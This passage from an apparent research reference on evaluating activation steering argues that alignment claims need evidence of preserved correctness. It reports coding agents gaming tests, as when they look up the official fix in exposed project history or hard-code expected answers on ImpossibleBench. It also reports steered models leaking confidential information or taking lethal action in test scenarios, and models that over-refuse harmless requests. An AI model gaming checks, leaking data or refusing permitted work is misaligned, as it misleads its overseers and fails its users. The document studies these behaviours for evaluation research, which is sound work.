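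Cheating makes the pass rates even harder to interpret. The researchers mistakenly left each project's later history in the agent's working copy, including the change that fixed the problem. The agent looked up this history in 6 of 100 attempts when steered towards a human grader and in 15 when steered towards an automated one. If steering towards an automated grader made the agent worse at writing fixes but more likely to find the official one, the two effects could cancel out in the pass rate. The difference in cheating is itself uncertain, since the exact test would give p ≈ 0.06 if the two sets of lookups overlapped only by chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision meant to make cheating harder, cites an earlier report of the same exposed-history flaw. Work that passes the tests can also be unacceptable, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports.

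The same vector had large effects on other tests. Steering towards an automated grader made the model more likely to take lethal action in a test scenario and less accurate on TruthfulQA. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with faulty tests, the model cheated more when steered towards a human grader, the opposite of what happened on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers think this may be partly because the model was acting as though a person would read its explanation of the cheat.

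Some of the effects on agents may have little to do with grading. A reader repeated several of the tests with a random vector of the same length. At the stronger of two settings, the model leaked confidential information in 48% of runs with the random vector added and 94% with it subtracted. Tests of a steered agent therefore need both an unsteered agent and a random vector for comparison.

### Fewer shortcuts and fewer solutions

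ImpossibleBench measures cheating by changing the tests so that they contradict the written task. An agent can pass only by violating its instructions, for example by writing the expected answers into its code. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, subtracted a "cheating direction" from a coding agent's activations on 103 of these tasks. One version subtracted it only while the model read the prompt, and another subtracted it throughout the sequence. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that no task counts in both.

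| Steering | Cheated | Solved legitimately | Cheating as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% | 25% |
| While reading the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% | 23% |
| Throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% | 7% |

Steering only during the prompt halved cheating, but it also nearly halved legitimate solutions. The share of successes that involved cheating hardly changed, so the agent may just have become less capable. Steering throughout made cheating rarer relative to legitimate solutions, but it removed about seven cheats and ten legitimate solutions. The thesis calls the loss of legitimate solutions comparable to the reduction in cheating, which slightly understates the loss. No honest program can pass the altered tests, so the legitimate solutions must have been scored in some other way.

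On the tasks where the model cheated most, it never cheated and solved 31.3% legitimately when steered during the prompt, while it cheated on 6.3% and solved 50% legitimately when steered throughout. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 16 tasks, in which case the two versions differ by one cheat and three legitimate solutions.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller loss in performance. They steered Qwen3.5-27B at one layer on 30 ImpossibleBench tasks and on the original tasks with correct tests, running each version twice for up to 120 turns. Some of their vectors were differences in mean activations, and others were trained to make honest statements more likely and cheating statements less likely. They either added a vector at every reasoning token or capped the activations,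 which changed only tokens whose activations went too far in the cheating direction.

| Intervention | Cheated, faulty tests | Submitted honestly, faulty tests | Solved, correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Rules against cheating in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Difference in means, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Difference in means, added at −8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |
| Trained vector, capped at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
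| Trained vector, added at 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |

The fall in cheating is large and appears with several kinds of vector. The rise in solved tasks from 75% to 82% is much less convincing, because it is only four more successful runs out of 60. It is also one of the two best results among 20 steering settings, and the model solved only 72% when the same vector was made slightly stronger. The average across all 20 settings is about 73%, so steering seems to have had little effect on ability in this experiment. But a drop like the one to 63% could matter to a user, and 30 tasks are too few to show which settings are safe.

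Honest submissions can also increase because the agent gives up early. The difference-in-means vector partly represents finishing a task, so steering away from cheating also pushes the agent to submit what it has. The runs with correct tests help check for this, because an agent that gave up early would solve fewer tasks in them.

Rules in the prompt did almost as well as the best vector and were simpler to apply. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile, and found that adding one sentence telling the agent to ignore such rules undid most of the benefit. But they didn't give steered agents the same sentence, so the test doesn't show that steering is more robust. Training may be better than either. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found that a method applied during training suppressed cheating on coding tasks more robustly than steering did.

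Meek and colleagues also tested steering on written requests that invite cheating, and counted the answers that were neither cheats nor "degenerate" (broken). At the strongest setting, steering raised the share of these answers from 54% to 83%, even though degenerate answers also rose from 4% to 11%. This measure is close to a joint success rate, but an answer that passes could still contain factual mistakes.

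### Larger models and models in use

Most of these experiments used models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. The larger Llama-3.3-70B played Among Us, a game in which crewmates try to identify a hidden impostor. According to *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, steering towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95%. This increase doesn't show that the steered model still produces working output, because the crewmates would also win more often if steering made the impostor incoherent. A fairer test of ability would include games in which the steered model is a crewmate.

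In 2024, Anthropic tested steering on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers strengthened or weakened internal features related to social bias, and also measured accuracy on multiple-choice exams. Moderate steering left accuracy mostly intact, while strong steering could make the model unusable. Some features also changed kinds of bias they did not seem related to. Developers therefore have a reason to look for a safe range of steering strengths, but exam questions don't test whether that range is also safe for an agent that works for hours.

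Observing a deployed model can't show how steering affects its work unless some tasks run without steering. Suppose a company turns on a steering vector for every customer and the share of completed tasks rises from 70% to 73%. Customers may have brought easier tasks that week, or an engineer may have fixed one of the agent's tools. Fewer complaints might mean that the work improved or that dissatisfied customers left. The company could separate these explanations by randomly assigning tasks to the steered and unsteered versions. It would have to assign whole tasks rather than single replies, because a mistake in a steered turn can cause a failure many unsteered turns later.

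## What evidence an alignment claim should require

Few researchers can run an experiment on a company's customers, and many claims about steering don't need one. This reference therefore proposes requiring more evidence for stronger claims. A broken C++ program is still evidence that a direction in a model's activations is related to C++, but broken outputs count against a claim to have made a model safer to use.

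### Three claims and the evidence for each

Each claim in the table also needs the evidence listed for the claims above it.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This direction influences the concept" | Hit rate with and without the vector | Without the unmodified rate, readers can't tell how much the vector changed. |
| | The same test with random vectors of equal length | Any large disturbance might change the output, so the chosen direction has to do more than a random one. |
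| "This method controls behaviour" | Joint success rate on the same outputs | A person who asks for C++ needs a program that is in C++ and works. |
| | The same request made in the prompt | If one sentence in the prompt works as well, most users have no reason to steer. |
| "This is alignment progress" | A safety-relevant target | Control over a harmless preference, such as a chart library, doesn't make a model safer. |
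| | Non-inferiority on tasks with executable or checkable answers | A small experiment can easily miss a serious loss, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence. |
| | Settings fixed on held-out data | The best of many settings usually looks better on the data used to pick it than on new data. |
| | Tests for other safety changes | A vector that improves one safety property can make another worse. |
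| | Results across the full range of strengths | A single strength doesn't show how quickly working outputs disappear as the effect grows. |

Rahman and colleagues come close to supporting the first claim for programming languages and libraries. They steered each pair in both directions, sometimes against the prompt, and random damage would be unlikely to push a model towards PyTorch in one case and TensorFlow in the other. However, they didn't try random vectors.

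Editing and unlearning need slightly different comparisons than steering does. For an edit, the prompting baseline is the original model with the new fact in its prompt. For unlearning, it is the original model with an instruction not to discuss the topic. Joint success in unlearning means a coherent reply that doesn't reveal the forgotten material. A random weight change of the same size as the real one can replace the random vector, and the number of edits or the learning rate can replace the steering strength.

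Several of these requirements come from existing proposals. Ding and colleagues use pass-or-fail gates with thresholds set in advance, Ren and colleagues would judge unlearned models by the developer's normal release tests, and Tessa and colleagues score the security and function of code together. SteerScope, the suite from Yang and colleagues, includes the random vectors, prompting baseline and range of strengths. This section adds the link between the evidence and the strength of the claim.

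### Redesigning the C++ test

Rahman and colleagues also present steering as a lightweight alternative to prompting. This is a claim about control, and testing it requires a new version of their Python and C++ experiment.

The prompts need to change first, because the existing tests call functions that the neutral versions no longer name. A fixed interface would solve this. Every prompt could ask for a complete program that reads plain text and prints its answer. For the earlier problem about the largest negative and smallest positive number, the prompt might add:

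- The first line of input gives the number of integers, and the second line gives the integers.
- Print the two answers with a space between them.
- If either number does not exist, print "missing" in its place.

The original problem uses "None", a Python keyword that would hint at the language. The evaluator runs each program on the same inputs, whatever its language, and compares the printed text with the right answer, so the tests also show whether a program written in Python instead of the target language works.

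Somebody would have to convert the existing tests to this format, then check each task by running a known correct solution in both languages. Cassano and colleagues translated two collections of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, so there are several hundred tasks to convert. *Multi-LCB* (2026) could supply more tasks. It uses the same tasks for 12 languages, including Python and C++, and compiles and runs each program against hidden tests.

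Before starting, the researcher would split the tasks into separate groups: 100 to compute the vector, 100 to choose the layer and strength, and 800 for the final test. The researcher should choose the layer and strength that give the most working C++ programs, not just the most C++ outputs.

The main comparison is with the unsteered model when the prompt adds "Write the program in C++." To replace that sentence, steering should produce about as many working C++ programs. The margin is the loss a user would accept to avoid writing one sentence, so 5 percentage points is, if anything, generous. If the outcome differs on 25% of tasks and steering does no harm on average, an 80% chance of passing requires

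N = 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² = 784

or about 800 tasks. With the original study's 81 test prompts, the same calculation gives a margin of about 16 points.

The table shows how to report the results. Its figures are invented and would fail the test. The first column comes from a judge model, as in the original study, and the other two come from running the programs. The random-vector row should combine results from several vectors, since any single one might be unusual.

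| Condition | Labelled C++ | Works, in either language | C++ and works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, neutral prompt | 3% | 62% | 2% |
| Random vectors, neutral prompt | 3% | 61% | 2% |
| No steering, prompt asks for C++ | 98% | 56% | 55% |
| Steering, neutral prompt | 94% | 47% | 45% |

Steering nearly matches the prompt on hit rate but produces only 360 working C++ programs, compared with 440 for the prompt. If steering succeeded on 60 tasks where the prompt failed and failed on 140 where the prompt succeeded, the 95% interval for the difference is −13.4 to −6.6 points. The whole interval is beyond the 5-point margin set in advance, so steering does unacceptable harm by that standard.

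Asking for C++ in the prompt lowers the share of working programs from 62% to 56%, probably because the model is worse at C++ than at Python. Steering lowers it by another 9 points, which the change of language doesn't explain.

A much closer result could fail too. Suppose steering gave 53% working C++ programs and the prompt gave 55%, and the two methods again had different outcomes on 200 tasks. The interval would run from −5.5 to +1.5 points, just past the margin, so the researcher would need a larger test before claiming that steering matches prompting.

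Producing C++ isn't a safety goal, so even a clear pass would support only a claim that the method controls the model's output. A researcher could keep most of this design but target secure code and replace the language label with a security test. They would then add tests for other changes in safety and repeat the measurements at several intervention strengths.

### The cost of the tests

The redesigned test needs 3,200 programs for its four conditions, plus those used to choose the settings. That is far fewer than the 70,000 replies per method and layer that AxBench requires, and a short program usually runs in seconds. Writing new tests is the expensive part. At the $48 per question that WMDP cost, 800 new tasks would cost about $38,000, so researchers should reuse existing tests where they can.

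Cost is a stronger objection for agents, which may take 200 turns to finish one task. A small team can't run 800 such tasks under four conditions. The proposal should therefore allow a wider margin if the researcher sets it in advance and reports it prominently. If 20% of outcomes change, 157 tasks give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 10 points. That result is useful, and readers can decide whether the margin is narrow enough for their purpose.

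Researchers can reasonably reduce testing in two other ways. The strength curve can use fewer tasks than the final test, because it only has to show roughly where the losses begin. A researcher with hundreds of targets can run the resource-intensive tests on a random sample of them.

### Research that isn't meant to be useful

Interpretability researchers who change a model only to learn how it works have no reason to keep it useful. The proposal allows for this because it does not require a test of correctness for claims about influence.

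Broken outputs can mislead even a researcher who doesn't care about usefulness. For example, a vector that makes the model produce empty files could appear to represent secure code, because empty files pass a security scan. A comparison with random vectors of the same length might not reveal the mistake, because those vectors may do less damage. The evidence for influence should therefore include a count of empty, repetitive and unreadable outputs, which takes little extra work. A paper should also lose its exemption from correctness tests when its abstract or conclusion recommends the method for controlling a model.

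### When a safety gain is worth lost correctness

A developer might accept fewer working programs to prevent a disaster. Researchers call this kind of sacrifice the alignment tax. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the term first appeared in a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea. LessWrong's page on the term counts developer time and extra computing as part of the tax, along with lost performance. According to that page, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned model if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax, aligning the model destroys all its performance.

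*SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal version for reasoning models. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) is its performance afterwards, then

safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), or 0 if performance did not fall

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax more broadly, as a loss of general performance, including code completion, that safety training "will inevitably" cause. "Inevitably" is too strong for interventions in general, since some of the steering experiments described earlier improved both security and correctness. But the survey also reports that methods for reducing the tax have usually left a slight loss. During safety training, one such method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning (*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026).

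The tax can differ a lot between models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tests a method with an adjustable alignment strength. The table compares accuracy at strengths of 0 and 2.

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% → 61.1% | 57.0% → 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.4% → 61.1% | 82.2% → 65.5% |

The paper describes reasoning as decreasing "slightly", which is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost a fifth of its correct mathematics answers with a smaller gain in truthfulness. Results at more intervention strengths would help a developer find out whether a weaker intervention keeps most of the gain.

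In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike suggests measuring an alignment tax as the extra compute needed to recover lost performance. If a model has to generate two answers for every task and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This measure works well for code with tests. Suppose steering reduces the number of tasks solved from 50 to 40 out of 100. If a second attempt also succeeds 40% of the time, retrying 25 of the failed tasks would solve another 10, so the tax is 25%. But the model may be much less likely to solve a task it has already failed. The user also needs a way to tell which answers failed.

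The acceptable tax depends on the use. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can move to a less aligned model. For AI systems that do alignment research, he thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

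This objection is right about the margin, and no single figure would suit every use. A researcher should be free to choose a large margin if they name the intended use and justify the choice before seeing the results. They should also report how many correct outputs were lost for each safety gain. On path traversal, DuoSteer removed 2 vulnerable programs and lost 8 correct ones, which is a poor trade for most developers. An intervention that prevented 50 dangerous replies with the same loss could be well worth using. In either case, the claim should include the loss, for example "safer, with up to 10 points fewer working programs".

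### Preserved ability and progress on safety

Another objection is that preserving a model's abilities is capability work, not alignment work. The objection is right that keeping a model's exam scores doesn't make it safer. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), two models with strong general reasoning did significantly worse on safety tasks than models trained with the paper's safety method. More ability can even make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon.

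Under this proposal, then, a model must keep its abilities, but only the safety result can show alignment progress. The condition is necessary because a safety score can improve when a model gets more capable or when it breaks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. It combined the standard benchmark results of each of dozens of models into one capability score, then compared the models' ranking by that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table, higher safety scores are always better, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score as less safe.

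| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | +0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
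| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

*Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were closely tied to general ability. It recommends that developers claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved relative to capability. A simpler rule is to compare safety methods on the same model, but the paper considers this weak because later researchers tend to ignore it. Tests of interventions normally follow the simpler rule, so a larger model can't explain an improvement, but the intervention itself may have changed the model's ability.

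A vector that raises a TruthfulQA score, for example, might just make the model more accurate, which would be useful but weak evidence of greater honesty. The negative correlations suggest the opposite risk, that damaging a model could improve its score on tests of sycophancy or dangerous knowledge. These correlations come from comparisons between models, so they don't prove that damaging one model would have this effect. The unlearning experiments are more direct evidence, because pure gibberish earned good forgetting scores.

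Tests of agents have the same weakness. In an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, note that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can score well. R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, has a related flaw. Its score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If π is the share of unsafe records, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

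F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, this is 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe records, would give the constant answer only 0.5.

Evidence for alignment progress should include a check of the safety test itself. Researchers can run the test on a dummy model that always gives the same answer and on a model broken by strong random steering. If either scores well, the test can't support the claim unless it is combined with a measure of correctness. Researchers should also report the change in general ability next to the change in safety, so that readers can see whether one might explain the other.

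Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Whether two benchmarks used an LLM judge predicted their agreement better than whether they tested the same concept. A researcher should therefore use at least two tests for each important safety property, preferably with different kinds of scoring. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones, so a report on refusal should always include both scores.

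### Outputs with no executable test

The proposal accepts checkable tasks as well as executable ones, because nobody can run an essay or medical advice, but these outputs often contain parts that someone can check, like the summaries and travel plans in the previous section. For example, a doctor could look for errors in medical advice without knowing which model wrote it.

Where an LLM judge does the checking, the researcher should first measure how well it finds errors. They could take 100 correct answers, insert a realistic mistake into half of them and see which ones the judge rejects. If s is the share of faulty answers it rejects and f is the share of correct answers it wrongly rejects, then

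measured change in the error rate = (s − f) × true change

For example, a judge might reject 30 of the 50 faulty answers and 5 of the 50 correct ones, so s = 0.6 and f = 0.1. An intervention that adds 10 points of errors would appear to add only 5. To rule out a true loss of 10 points, the researcher must rule out a measured loss of 5, which takes roughly four times as many tasks. The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally good at finding errors with and without the intervention. A vector that makes false statements sound more confident might break that assumption, so some of the planted errors should come from steered outputs.

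Some questions, such as whether a poem is moving, have no answer that everyone would accept. Blind comparisons by human readers can show whether people still like the steered model's poems, but not whether its advice is still correct. A claim based only on such comparisons should therefore cover only the kind of writing that the readers compared.
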